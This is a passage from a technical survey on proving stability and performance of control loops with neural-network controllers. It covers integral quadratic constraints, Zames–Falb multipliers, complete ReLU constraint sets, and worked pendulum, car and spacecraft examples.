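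A hard constraint on Δ isn't always sufficient, because the known part of the loop has to satisfy an opposite inequality. *Conditions for the equivalence between IQC and graph separation stability results* (Carrasco and Seiler, 2017) shows that this inequality can also fail at finite times. In the paper's example, the known part halves its input, and the total in its inequality should be negative. For a test signal of unit energy, the total settles at −1.25 under two factorisations, but under one of them it is positive until a time of about 2.8. Under the other, whose filter is stable and has a stable inverse, it is negative throughout. An analyst who picks the wrong filter may therefore find no certificate for a loop that passes the frequency test.

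Soft constraints can still be used when no hard factorisation exists, but they take more work. Carrasco and Seiler quote a lemma that uses a function of the filter's current state to bound how far the running total can fall below zero, and a proof can allow for that shortfall. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) uses soft constraints over finite time horizons and reports that they can give less conservative results even when a hard factorisation is available.

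### What Δ can describe

The table lists five common modelling errors and gives a simple inequality for each. For unmodelled dynamics, the gain is the largest factor by which the unknown system can amplify a signal at any frequency.

| Modelling error | Inequality | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Input gain wrong by up to 10% | 0.01p² − q² ≥ 0 | at every step |
| Unmodelled dynamics with gain at most 0.1 | Σ(0.01p² − q²) ≥ 0 | for every N |
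| Delay of at most D steps | Σ(D²(p(k) − p(k−1))² − q(k)²) ≥ 0 | for every N |
| Saturation at u_max, q = sat(p) | (q − αp)(p − q) ≥ 0, with α = u_max/p_max | while \|p\| ≤ p_max |
| Pendulum curve, q = θ − sin θ | q(0.087θ − q) ≥ 0 | while \|θ\| ≤ 0.73 |

The inequality for saturation is a local sector bound, and choosing p_max has the same effect as choosing the interval for a neuron. Iannelli and colleagues analysed the pitching motion of a NASA aircraft model with a limit on its elevator, the control surface on the tail. They first used the sector [0, 1], which is valid for every command but includes an elevator that never moves. The certified region was almost the same as the one for the uncontrolled aircraft and did not depend on the elevator limit. To fix this, they computed the largest pitch rate within the certified region, which bounds the command and so raises the lower edge of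 the sector.

Models of real machines have several errors at once. Each error adds an inequality, and the solver computes a separate weight for each inequality. For example, Montazeri and Siami use a single LMI to combine inequalities for a time delay and for uncertain matrix entries with the network's local sectors.

### The robust stability theorem

The second theorem of Yin and colleagues puts these parts together. The plant is now

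x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B₁q(k) + B₂u(k)
p(k) = Cx(k) + D₁q(k) + D₂u(k)
q = Δ(p)

where the matrices B₁, D₁ and so on belong to the plant and not to the filter. The state of the filter joins that of the plant to form an extended state ζ = (x, ψ), and the function V(ζ) = ζᵀPζ depends on both. The theorem asks for a positive definite P, nonnegative weights λᵢ for the neurons, and a matrix M from the set that is valid for Δ. For every nonzero combination of ζ, w and q they must satisfy

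V(ζ⁺) − V(ζ) + 2 Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) + rᵀMr < 0

The left side is the old condition plus one term for Δ. It is linear in P, λ and M, so the search is still a semidefinite program. The requirement that E keep the first-layer inputs within their intervals still applies, with zeros in the entries for ψ.

As before, the proof goes one step at a time. If ζ has stayed in E up to step N, adding up the condition over those steps gives

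V(ζ(N+1)) ≤ V(ζ(0)) − ε Σ ‖ζ(k)‖²

for some small positive ε, because the sector terms and the hard IQC contribute nothing negative to the left side. So ζ is still in E at step N + 1. The sum of ‖ζ(k)‖² can never exceed V(ζ(0))/ε, which forces ζ to converge to zero.

The filter starts at ψ = 0, so the certified starting states are those for which (x, 0) lies in E. They form the ellipsoid xᵀPₓx ≤ 1, where Pₓ is the block of P that multiplies the plant's state. During a run, x may leave this ellipsoid for a while, because only (x, ψ) has to stay in E.

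Yin and colleagues also assume that Δ starts at rest and returns zero when its input is zero. The theorem therefore does not directly cover a motor still responding to old commands when the run begins. It also excludes a constant offset, such as a sensor that always reads half a degree too high, because an offset moves the equilibrium.

Several papers keep this structure but change the constraint or the property. Lessard and colleagues multiply the kth term of the sum by ρ⁻²ᵏ, with ρ below 1, to guarantee a speed of convergence. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)* applies this weighted form to uncertain plants measured at irregular intervals. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) treats incremental stability, which concerns the difference between two runs of the same loop.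 Adding a disturbance to the same inequality also bounds how strongly the loop amplifies that disturbance.

### Describing neurons by their slopes

IQCs can describe both the plant and the neurons more precisely. A sector inequality constrains each time step separately, so it allows a neuron that receives the input 1 twice to output 0.2 the first time and 0.9 the second. A fixed function can't do this, and an inequality that links successive steps can rule it out.

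Turner derives such inequalities from convexity. Let φ be a function that passes through zero and never decreases, and let F(v) be the area under its graph from 0 to v. F is never negative, and it is convex because its slope φ never decreases. A convex function lies above its tangents, so for two successive inputs

φ(v(k)) (v(k) − v(k−1)) ≥ F(v(k)) − F(v(k−1))

Add this up over the steps, with the value before the start set to zero. On the right, everything cancels except F(v(N)), which is not negative. The left-hand total is therefore nonnegative at every N, which makes it a hard IQC. Lessard and colleagues extend the argument to functions with slopes between m and L. With w(k) = φ(v(k)), their result is

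Σ (w(k) − m v(k)) (L(v(k) − v(k−1)) − (w(k) − w(k−1))) ≥ 0

This is the off-by-one IQC. For tanh, m is 0 and L is 1. The impossible neuron above gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −0.47, which violates the constraint, while the true tanh gives about 0.18.

Zames–Falb multipliers generalise the off-by-one IQC by replacing v(k−1) and w(k−1) with weighted sums of earlier values, where the weights are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. Setting all the weights to zero gives the sector bound, and putting a weight of 1 on the previous step gives the off-by-one IQC. For functions with the symmetry of tanh, φ(−v) = −φ(v), some weights may be negative as long as their absolute values add up to at most 1. Turner credits the original idea to R. O'Shea, whose papers preceded those of Zames and Falb. He also reports evidence that these multipliers come close to proving stability whenever a loop is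 stable for every function with the given slopes. The hard part in practice is choosing the weights from such a large family.

The family also includes comparisons with later values, which seem incompatible with a proof that moves forward in time. Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021) solve this in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* by having the filter store recent inputs and outputs. At step k, it can then pair the output from step k − 1 with the current input, which comes one step later. They prove that the resulting constraint is hard and that the weights enter linearly, so a semidefinite program can choose them together with P.

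### The pendulum and the car

In the pendulum experiment, Δ produces the error q = θ − sin θ, and the equation for the angular velocity becomes

ω(k+1) = 0.392(θ(k) − q(k)) + 0.733ω(k) + 0.533 sat(u(k))

Yin and colleagues constrain q with the sector [0, 0.087] and an off-by-one IQC for slopes between 0 and 0.2548. Both constraints hold for lean angles up to 0.73 radians, or about 42 degrees. The torque limit has a local sector. The lower edge of this sector is 0.7 divided by the largest torque the network can command while its first-layer inputs stay between −0.1 and 0.1. The network's neurons have only sector constraints.

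The solver found an ellipse of angles and velocities that satisfies all the conditions, so the guarantee applies to the pendulum with its sine term and torque limit. The ellipse must fit inside the range where the constraints on q are valid, so this certificate cannot extend beyond 42 degrees, although the motor can hold the rod at angles up to about 72 degrees.

The car experiment tests the network against an error with memory. The plant's four states are the car's distance from the lane edge, its heading error, and their rates of change. The network has the same design as the pendulum's and was also trained by reinforcement learning. Its steering command u is limited to 30 degrees, and Δ then adds an error q = Δ(sat(u)), where Δ can be any stable linear system with gain at most 0.1. The network was trained on curved roads, but the analysis assumes a straight one.

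Yin and colleagues computed the certified region twice with first-layer intervals of ±0.6, once with sectors alone and once with off-by-one IQCs added for the neurons. Adding the IQCs reduced the sum of the diagonal entries of Pₓ, which the solver minimises, from 4.4 to 2.9, and raised the determinant of Pₓ⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as the paper states, so the region's volume grew by a factor of about 1.9 rather than 3.4. In four dimensions, that makes the region about 17 percent wider on average in each direction.

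Pauli and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same controller and searched for the best interval in each case:

| Constraints on the neurons | Smallest diagonal sum of Pₓ | Largest feasible interval | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors only | 3.84 | 0.67 | 0.9 s |
| Sectors and the previous step | 2.73 | 1.47 | 124 s |
| Sectors and both neighbouring steps | 2.70 | 1.51 | 2,095 s |

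Nearly all the improvement comes from the comparison with the previous step. Adding the next step makes the region only slightly larger and takes seventeen times as long.

Their other experiment uses a linearised pendulum and a network with two layers of five tanh neurons and no biases. Inequalities that link each neuron's own values over time hardly enlarged the certified region. But when every neuron applies the same function, the inequalities can also compare one neuron with another, and this gave significantly larger regions. Biases generally prevent such comparisons, because each neuron's equilibrium then sits at a different point on the tanh curve.

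The bound of 0.1 on the car's steering error covers a constant gain error of up to 10 percent and any small, stable linear dynamics missing from the model, but not a delay of even one 0.02-second time step. The error from that delay exceeds 10 percent of the command for steering motions faster than about 0.8 cycles per second, and it reaches 200 percent for a command that switches sign at every step. A car whose steering responds one step late would need a certificate with a constraint for delays.

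## Can performance be certified as well as stability?

A stable loop can still perform badly. For example, a car might swing a metre to either side after every gust before it settles in its lane. Engineers therefore also want limits on how far disturbances move the plant, the total penalty accumulated over a run, and how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable. They can derive all three by adding terms to the inequality on V that proves stability.

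### Bounding the effect of a disturbance

Let d be an outside signal that pushes on the plant, such as wind, and let e be the signal we want to keep small, such as the distance from the lane centre. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared values, and its size is the square root of its energy. The ℓ2 gain is the largest possible ratio of the size of e to the size of d when the loop starts at its equilibrium. To show that it is at most γ, we look for a function V, zero at the equilibrium and never negative, that satisfies at every step

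V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖²

This is a dissipation inequality. If V measures stored energy, the right side limits how much the store can gain in one step. As before, summing over steps 0 to N leaves only the first and last values of V. The first is zero and the last is not negative, so

Σ‖e(k)‖² ≤ γ² Σ‖d(k)‖²

For a loop with a neural network, the sector inequalities enter as before. The condition for every nonzero combination of x, w and d is

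V(x⁺) − V(x) + ‖e‖² − γ²‖d‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

The condition is linear in P, the weights λᵢ and γ², so a semidefinite program can minimise γ² directly. Modelling errors add terms to it, as in the robust stability theorem. With d = 0 it implies the earlier Lyapunov inequality, so the same matrices also prove stability.

The test is exact if the loop contains no neurons or modelling errors. *Output-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Dissipativity and H₂ Performance of Autoregressive Systems* (2026) restates the known result that a linear system has gain below γ if and only if a suitable P exists. Any conservatism in the neural case therefore comes from describing the nonlinear parts by inequalities.

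That slack can be large. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the gain of a linear system connected to four ReLU units as the connection is strengthened. With the units disconnected, the gain is 39.8. With a previously known set of constraints for ReLU, the bound rises without limit as the strength approaches 0.699. With every quadratic constraint that ReLU satisfies, the solver still finds a finite bound at strengths up to about 1.10. Between these two strengths, the loop is stable but the older constraints give no finite bound.

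### The one-neuron loop with a disturbance

Add a disturbance to the one-neuron loop and use the state as the output:

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x) + d, e = x

For |x| ≤ 1.91, tanh(x) lies between 0.5x and x. Apart from d, each step therefore multiplies the state by a growth factor a between 0.4 and 0.8. Take V = 5x² and γ = 5. When a = 0.8,

V(x⁺) − V(x) + x² − 25d² = 5(0.8x + d)² − 4x² − 25d² = −0.8(x − 5d)²

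which is never positive. When a = 0.4, the same expression equals −3.2x² + 4xd − 20d², which is never positive either. The expression is convex in a, so this also holds for every factor in between, and the gain is at most 5. The linearised loop, x⁺ = 0.4x + d, has a gain of only 1/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67.

The bound of 5 holds only while the state stays in the interval. Since |x⁺| ≤ 0.8|x| + |d|, disturbances with |d| ≤ 0.38 cannot push it out. Some limit on the disturbance is unavoidable, because the controller can hold the state still against a constant disturbance of at most about 0.43, the peak of 0.8 tanh(x) − 0.2x. A constant disturbance of 0.44 eventually drives the state past 4, after which the state keeps growing even if the disturbance stops, so the loop has no finite gain over all disturbances.

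Other intervals give other bounds (disturbance limits rounded down):

| Interval for x | Largest growth factor | Gain bound | Disturbance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| −1.32 to 1.32 | 0.67 | 3.1 | 0.42 |
| −1.91 to 1.91 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 0.38 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.93 | 15 | 0.19 |
| −3.9 to 3.9 | 0.995 | 200 | 0.019 |

For a loop that starts at rest, the interval of ±1.32 gives a lower gain and a higher disturbance limit than ±1.91. The wider interval is useful because it covers starting states further out. If the loop starts at rest and |d| stays below 0.38, the state never passes 0.84 and the gain is at most 2.2. A long, steady disturbance of 0.38 comes close to that gain.

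*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) defines robust performance by two requirements. The state must stay in a given region, and the dissipation inequality must hold there, for every modelling error in the uncertainty set and every disturbance up to a stated size.

The first requirement also gives a tighter bound on peaks in |x|. If d stays at 0.38 for 100 steps, the summed inequality alone would allow |x| to reach 8.5, because it limits only total energy. The interval argument gives a bound of 1.91.

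### Comparing two runs

The ordinary gain measures deviations from a known equilibrium. Biases in the network can move that equilibrium, and an unknown modelling error can move it to an unknown place. The incremental gain avoids this problem by comparing two runs of the same loop, with disturbances d and d′ and outputs e and e′. It is at most γ if, for every N,

Σ‖e(k) − e′(k)‖² ≤ γ² Σ‖d(k) − d′(k)‖² + χ(x(0), x′(0))

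where χ depends only on the two starting states and is zero when they are equal. The LMI is almost the same as before, but it applies to differences between the runs. Biases cancel in these differences, and limits on the slope of each activation function replace the sector bounds.

An incremental gain bound is a stronger property than an ordinary gain bound. In the one-neuron loop, each step multiplies a small difference between two runs by approximately the slope of 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x), which is 1.13 at x = 1.91. Without a disturbance, runs starting at 1.90 and 1.91 both converge to zero, but they move further apart in the first step. The slope is at most 0.8 only for |x| ≤ 0.88. On that interval, the earlier algebra gives an incremental gain of at most 5, while the ordinary gain is at most 2.3.

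*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* applies the idea to a simulated spacecraft docking with another. A network with biases and two hidden layers of 256 tanh units adds a correction to a linear controller, and each of the two thrust channels may be off by up to 5 percent. The full LMI bounds the incremental gain from thrust disturbances to relative position and velocity by 1.15. The best small-gain test, which represents the network only by its largest amplification, gives a bound of 1.79. Both bounds depend on the units, since the disturbance is in newtons and the output mixes metres with metres per second.

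Runs that all converge to one another need not settle at a point, because they could all follow the same moving path. The paper constructs a time-varying loop that passes the test but never comes to rest. If one undisturbed run settles, all the others must settle at the same point.

### How much gain and phase error the loop tolerates

Aviation regulators often state robustness requirements as margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the feedback can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how far, in degrees, the timing of an oscillation can shift before that happens. Each margin assumes that the other quantity stays fixed. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) points out that a loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable after an arbitrarily small change in both gain and phase together.

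The disk margin covers combined changes. In its symmetric form, it multiplies the control input by

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), for every complex number δ with |δ| < α

The magnitude of f is the change in gain, and its angle is the change in phase. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for all these factors, even if δ varies with frequency. It guarantees stability when only the gain changes, by a factor between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α). A second parameter, σ, can skew this range towards gain increases or decreases.

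*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) gives an example system that tolerates either a gain increase by a factor of up to 3.6 or a phase change of up to 29.1 degrees alone. The system's disk margin is 0.46, which guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.63 to 1.59 and phase changes of up to 25.8 degrees. These ranges are narrower, but the disk margin also guarantees stability for every combination of gain and phase in the disk.

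A neural network has no frequency response in the usual sense, so Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler replace δ with an unknown block whose ℓ2 gain is below α. The block can be nonlinear or change over time, and it satisfies the same kind of quadratic constraint as the unmodelled dynamics in the car example. One LMI can therefore combine this constraint with the neurons' sectors. Repeating the test for different values of α finds the largest α that the test can certify, and the same condition can guide training.

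For the linearised one-neuron loop, the disk margin is 0.93, which covers gain factors from 0.36 to 2.75 and phase changes of up to 50 degrees. The margin shrinks when the guarantee has to cover a wider region. For states up to 1.91, the actuator must deliver at least half of the command, so the disk margin for the whole region is at most 0.67. With less than half, the plant's growth exceeds the control at the edge of the region.

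### Bounding the cost of a run

Controllers are often judged by a cost that adds up state errors and control effort, with later steps counting less:

J = Σ βᵏ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu), with 0 < β ≤ 1

The matrices Q and R set the price of each error and of each unit of effort, and β is the discount factor. To bound J, Calafiore and El Ghaoui remove the disturbance from the gain condition, put the cost of one step in place of ‖e‖², and multiply V(x⁺) by β. Once the sector terms have done their work, the condition implies

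βV(x⁺) − V(x) + xᵀQx + uᵀRu ≤ 0

Multiplying the inequality for step k by βᵏ and summing over all steps gives J ≤ V(x(0)), so one certificate bounds the cost from every starting state. For random starting states, the expected cost is at most the average of V over those states. For a controller with biases, the same condition bounds the cost of deviations from its equilibrium.

In their example, the plant is again x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the cost per step is x² + 0.05u², and β is 0.98. The controller has two units that feed into each other, each with a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0.5 for negative ones. The certificate guarantees that the total cost is at most 1.3006 times the square of the starting state. The exact figure is 1.0744, so the bound is 21 percent too high.

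A finite discounted cost does not by itself prove stability, because the sum still converges if the state grows by less than a factor of 1/√β per step, where β is the discount factor. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state plant that is stable without control, but the controller with the lowest discounted cost makes it unstable for β between 0.02 and 0.12. Such values heavily favour the short term, and stability always returns when β is close enough to 1, though how close depends on the plant. In Calafiore and El Ghaoui's example, the cost of each step is high enough relative to V that their inequality also forces V to fall, so stability follows.

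### Upper bounds and quadratic goals

A certified cost is only an upper bound on the exact cost, so it is a poor guide to which of two controllers is better. When Calafiore and El Ghaoui disconnected the two units, the certified cost rose by about 4 percent, from 1.3006 to 1.3570. The exact cost rose by only 0.4 percent, from 1.0744 to 1.0789, so most of the apparent difference came from the looseness of the bounds.

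To prove that one controller beats another, we need an upper bound on the first controller's cost and a lower bound on the second's. Calafiore and El Ghaoui do this for the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u with |u| ≤ 1 and starting states spread evenly between −1 and 1. The cost is the expected sum of x² with discount factor β. A linear controller that never exceeds the input limit must use a gain of at most 1 on its first move, so its cost is at least 1/3 + β/12, even if it has memory. A two-unit ReLU network that computes −1.5x and cuts it off at ±1 has a cost of 1/3 + β/36.

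This advantage depends on which controllers are included in the comparison. The winning network is a linear controller with its output clipped, a design engineers have long used. The theorem excludes such designs because it requires linear controllers to stay within the limit without clipping. Calafiore and El Ghaoui also note that their networks cannot beat the best nonlinear controller that uses only the current measurement, since the networks belong to that class.

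All the bounds in this section also require a goal that we can write as a quadratic form of signals. This covers energy, effort, tracking error and passivity, which means that a system gives back no more energy than it has received. A limit such as the edge of a lane needs a separate condition that keeps the certified region inside it. Goals such as "reach the dock within ten minutes" or "slow down before turning" have no direct quadratic form, and neither do many of the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Even for a simple tracking error, a quadratic form penalizes +1 and −1 equally, so it cannot penalize drifting into oncoming traffic more than drifting onto the verge.

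## How much do the certificates understate what is true?

A loop may still be stable when the solver finds no certificate for it. Control engineers use the term "conservatism" for the gap between what is true of a loop and what a method can prove about it. This gap was almost zero for the one-neuron tanh controller, but the sector test could not certify the stable loop at all when the controller was the pair of ReLU neurons that computes u = −0.8x.

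### Where the proofs lose ground

Much of the loss comes from describing an activation function by inequalities that other functions satisfy too, such as the zero function in the sector [0, 1]. For the ReLU pair, we can remove this loss by using more of what we know about ReLU. Its output w is never negative, never less than its input v, and always equal to 0 or v. The pair has inputs x and −x and outputs w₁ and w₂, and ordinary algebra gives

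(w₁ − w₂ − x)² = w₁(w₁ − x) + w₂(w₂ + x) − w₁w₂ − (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x)

The first two products on the right are always zero, and the last two are never negative, so the square must be zero. This means w₁ − w₂ = x, and the controller is exactly −0.8x. With these constraints added, V = x² proves stability. The proof depends on the products w₁w₂ and (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x), which each involve both neurons, while a neuron-by-neuron sector test never compares one neuron with the other.

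Interval propagation adds slack in deeper layers. In the earlier example of two tanh neurons that cancel, the overestimated range gives the next neuron a local sector of [0.84, 1], so the proof must cover slopes that never occur at that neuron, and the excess width carries into later layers. Branch-and-bound programs, which split the input region into pieces and bound each piece separately, can remove much of this slack but take longer to run.

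The shape of V matters as well. Consider the loop

x⁺ = −0.3x − 1.7 ReLU(x)

One step takes a positive x to −2x and a negative x to −0.3x. Any two steps therefore multiply the state by exactly 0.6, so the loop is stable. But with one state, every quadratic V has the form Px², which quadruples in one step whenever x is positive, so this test fails even with a perfect description of ReLU. A function with a different slope on each side of zero does work. For example, the function V = 5x for positive x and V = 2|x| for negative x falls by at least 20 percent at every step. We can also keep the quadratic V and treat two steps as one, counting the ReLU as two neurons, which control theorists call lifting. V = x² falls over every double step, and constraints of the kind used above are enough to prove it.

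The last source of loss is computational. Products of nonnegative quantities lead to conditions on copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix M is copositive if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z without negative entries. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) is copositive because all its entries are positive, although one of its eigenvalues is −1. Deciding whether a large matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Solvers therefore require M to be the sum of a matrix without negative eigenvalues and a matrix without negative entries, a stricter condition that fits into a semidefinite program. Every copositive matrix up to size 4 by 4 meets this condition, but some of size 5 by 5 and larger do not.

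Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, used this relaxation to bring copositive multipliers into IQC analysis. They studied a network of six ReLUs whose outputs feed back into its inputs, and varied two of its weights over a grid. Adding copositive multipliers to Zames–Falb and sector-type multipliers let them prove stability for a larger set of weights. At one grid point, a simple copositive test proved stability where the Zames–Falb and sector-type multipliers together failed to.

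### Every quadratic constraint that ReLU satisfies

Several families of constraints are in use. Vahedi Noori and colleagues described every quadratic constraint that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies, which settled how far such constraints can be improved for ReLU.

Any quadratic constraint on a single ReLU neuron with input v and output w has the form av² + 2bvw + cw² ≥ 0. If v is positive, then w = v and the left side is (a + 2b + c)v². If v is negative, then w = 0 and the left side is av². The constraint is therefore valid exactly when a ≥ 0 and a + 2b + c ≥ 0.

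The general proof follows the same steps, starting from a fixed choice of which of the n inputs are positive and which are negative. Within this sign pattern ReLU is linear, because it copies the positive inputs and replaces the others by zero. The left side of the constraint then becomes a quadratic form in the sizes |v₁|, …, |vₙ|, which can be any nonnegative numbers. So the constraint holds throughout the pattern exactly when the matrix of that form is copositive. The 2ⁿ sign patterns give 2ⁿ copositivity conditions. If one of them fails, the vector on which it fails gives a ReLU input that violates the constraint, so nothing valid is missing from the set.

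Even the complete set of constraints is satisfied by both ReLU and its mirror image, −ReLU(−v), because a quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w). The mirror image keeps negative inputs and sets positive ones to zero. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that no third function satisfies all the constraints. One subset forces each neuron's output wᵢ to equal either 0 or its input vᵢ. Another, wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0, makes the outputs either all nonnegative or all nonpositive. A third, (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0, leaves only ReLU in the first case and only its mirror image in the second. The proof needs at least two neurons because it compares them in pairs. For a single neuron, w = 0 and w = v also satisfy every valid constraint.

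In a loop without biases, replacing ReLU with its mirror image at every step reverses the sign of every signal, and the new loop is stable exactly when the original is. Confusing the two consistently is therefore harmless, but constraints on single steps also allow ReLU at one step and its mirror image at the next. In the loop x⁺ = −0.3x − 1.7 ReLU(x), this alternation can double the state's magnitude at every step, so no test built on single-step quadratic constraints can certify the loop, whatever V it uses. Lifting helps here too, because it treats ReLU's outputs at two successive steps as those of two neurons, which cannot have opposite signs.

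The number of conditions in a complete set grows exponentially with the number of ReLU neurons. Four neurons need 16, and the 64 neurons of the pendulum's controller would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ if they were ReLUs. This growth comes from the sign patterns rather than from completeness itself. For the MaxMin activation, which sorts a pair of inputs by size, Vahedi Noori and colleagues obtain a complete set from only two ordinary matrix inequalities. For larger ReLU networks, they suggest using subsets. One of these combines the rule that w is 0 or v with copositive constraints on w and w − v. It already contains the single-step Zames–Falb constraints, so adding those changes nothing.

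### A loop with four ReLUs

The test case is the four-ReLU loop from the performance section, with a factor α that scales the effect of the ReLUs on the plant. The older constraints, which are the subset just described, prove stability only up to α = 0.699, while the complete set proves it up to about 1.10. Computing twenty bounds on the loop's gain took 22.1 seconds with the complete set and 17.5 seconds with the older constraints, a modest increase for a loop of this size.

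Vahedi Noori and colleagues do not compute the α at which the loop really loses stability, and they leave the conservatism of the complete set to future work, but their published matrices are enough to bound this α. The example comes from lifting a smaller loop, so the four ReLUs represent one ReLU at four successive steps. At α ≈ 1.579, the smaller loop has a cycle in which the ReLU's input repeats the sequence 1, −0.286, −0.713, −0.001. A loop that can cycle forever does not return to its equilibrium, so stability must first fail between 1.10 and 1.58. Longer cycles may exist at smaller α, which would narrow the range. Checking linear loops one at a time would again be misleading, because replacing the ReLU with straight lines of slope between 0 and 1 suggests a limit of about 2.75.

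Any gap above 1.10 comes from requiring V to be quadratic. In this example, the inputs and outputs of the ReLUs together determine the plant's state. If some quadratic V fell over every block of four steps, the inequality stating this would be a quadratic constraint that ReLU satisfies, so the complete set would contain it and the test would succeed. The relaxation of copositivity is also exact for four neurons. Therefore, up to the solver's accuracy, no quadratic V falls over every block of four steps beyond 1.10, and a stronger proof would need longer blocks or another kind of V. The constraints missing from the smaller set may contribute to the gap between 0.699 and 1.10, and so may the relaxation, which is not exact for that set's 8 by 8 copositive matrix.

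In a second example, Vahedi Noori and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify the difference between two inputs, for a network with three ReLUs. The standard constraints gave a bound of 1.2528. A complete set of constraints for differences between two inputs, which needs 4ⁿ conditions, gave 1.1817. The largest factor observed across ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the complete set's bound was correct to the digits shown and the standard bound was about 6 percent too high.

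### How close to exact are Zames–Falb multipliers?

For tanh, which is not piecewise linear, Zames–Falb multipliers remain the main tool. In Pauli and colleagues' steered-car example, moving from sector bounds to causal multipliers widened the certified ellipsoid by about 19 percent in each direction, assuming it kept its shape. Allowing acausal multipliers, which also compare a neuron's output with later inputs, widened it by only about another half a percent, while the number of unknowns rose from 2,754 to 9,442. These figures compare certificates with one another, not with the car's true region of attraction, so the small gain from acausal multipliers does not show that the certified region is nearly as large as the true one.

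The Zames–Falb test covers all functions that pass through zero and have slopes between 0 and a limit κ. *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers* (Wang, Carrasco and Heath, 2017) conjectures that if a loop fails the test because no suitable multiplier exists, at least one of these functions destabilises the loop. The paper also derives limits on the phase of any Zames–Falb multiplier. These limits can prove that no suitable multiplier exists, whereas a numerical search may fail only because it covered too small a family of multipliers.

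Partial confirmations followed, each for a class larger than the one in the conjecture. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of the Zames-Falb Multipliers for Bounded Operators* (Khong and Su, 2020) allows components with memory. It requires that the product of a component's input and output, summed over time, never increase when the input is shifted earlier or later. A component without memory meets this condition exactly when it is a nondecreasing function. A Zames–Falb multiplier is sufficient for stability against the whole class, and necessary for stability against a slightly larger class in which the condition need not hold for very short or very long shifts. As Khong and Su point out, enlarging the class makes necessity easier to prove, because the loop must then be stable with more components. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) gives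 a necessity result of this type in discrete time and leaves the original conjecture open.

*On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems* (Kharitenko and Scherer, 2022) identifies a class of systems for which the Zames–Falb test is exact. Each system in the class consists of d identical copies of the plant, connected through one function that maps d inputs to d outputs and satisfies a multidimensional version of the slope limit. The algebra of the test is the same for any number of copies, so passing it proves stability for all of them. The paper also proves the converse: if the test fails, some number of copies connected through some function of this kind form an unstable system, and the paper shows how to construct that function. However, an engineer with one plant and scalar activation functions may not need protection against functions that mix several copies.

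Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, then disproved the conjecture. For a nondecreasing function, Zames–Falb constraints contain only products of an input with an output, and among constraints of that form they are complete. Kharitenko also allowed squares and products of two inputs or two outputs. A first example, supplied by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, uses two inputs x₀ and x₁ with outputs y₀ and y₁:

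x₀² + x₁² + y₀² + y₁² + 1.5x₀y₀ + 2x₁y₀ − 4x₀y₁ + 1.5x₁y₁ ≥ 0

Every nondecreasing function through zero satisfies this inequality, but no Zames–Falb constraint implies it, even with squares added.

Kharitenko found all such constraints for N successive steps by using the fact that a nondecreasing function keeps its N outputs in the same order as its N inputs. Each of the (N + 1)! possible rankings of N numbers and zero gives one copositivity condition, much as each sign pattern does for ReLU. The table shows the largest slope limit κ for which each test proves stability of a loop with a two-state plant.

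| Steps N | Rankings | Zames–Falb | All order constraints (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.2845 | 0.3317 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.8035 | 1.2304 |
| 4 | 120 | 1.7046 | 2.0784 |
| 5 | 720 | 1.7336 | 2.1466 |
| 6 | 5,040 | 1.8315 | 2.1466 |

With any number of steps, Zames–Falb multipliers reach only 1.8408. An earlier criterion shows that the loop is unstable for some function in the class from κ = 2.1471. The new test therefore leaves almost no gap, and the Zames–Falb limit is about 14 percent too low. To rule out rounding errors, Kharitenko also gives a certificate in exact fractions for κ = 2, which already refutes the conjecture. Turner reported evidence that these multipliers come close to proving stability whenever it holds for the whole class, but this loop shows that there is at least one clear exception.

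Even an exact test for this class would be conservative for a neural network. The function that destabilises the loop just above 2.1471 may be very different from tanh, so a controller built from tanh could remain stable well above that value.

### Proving that a loop is unstable

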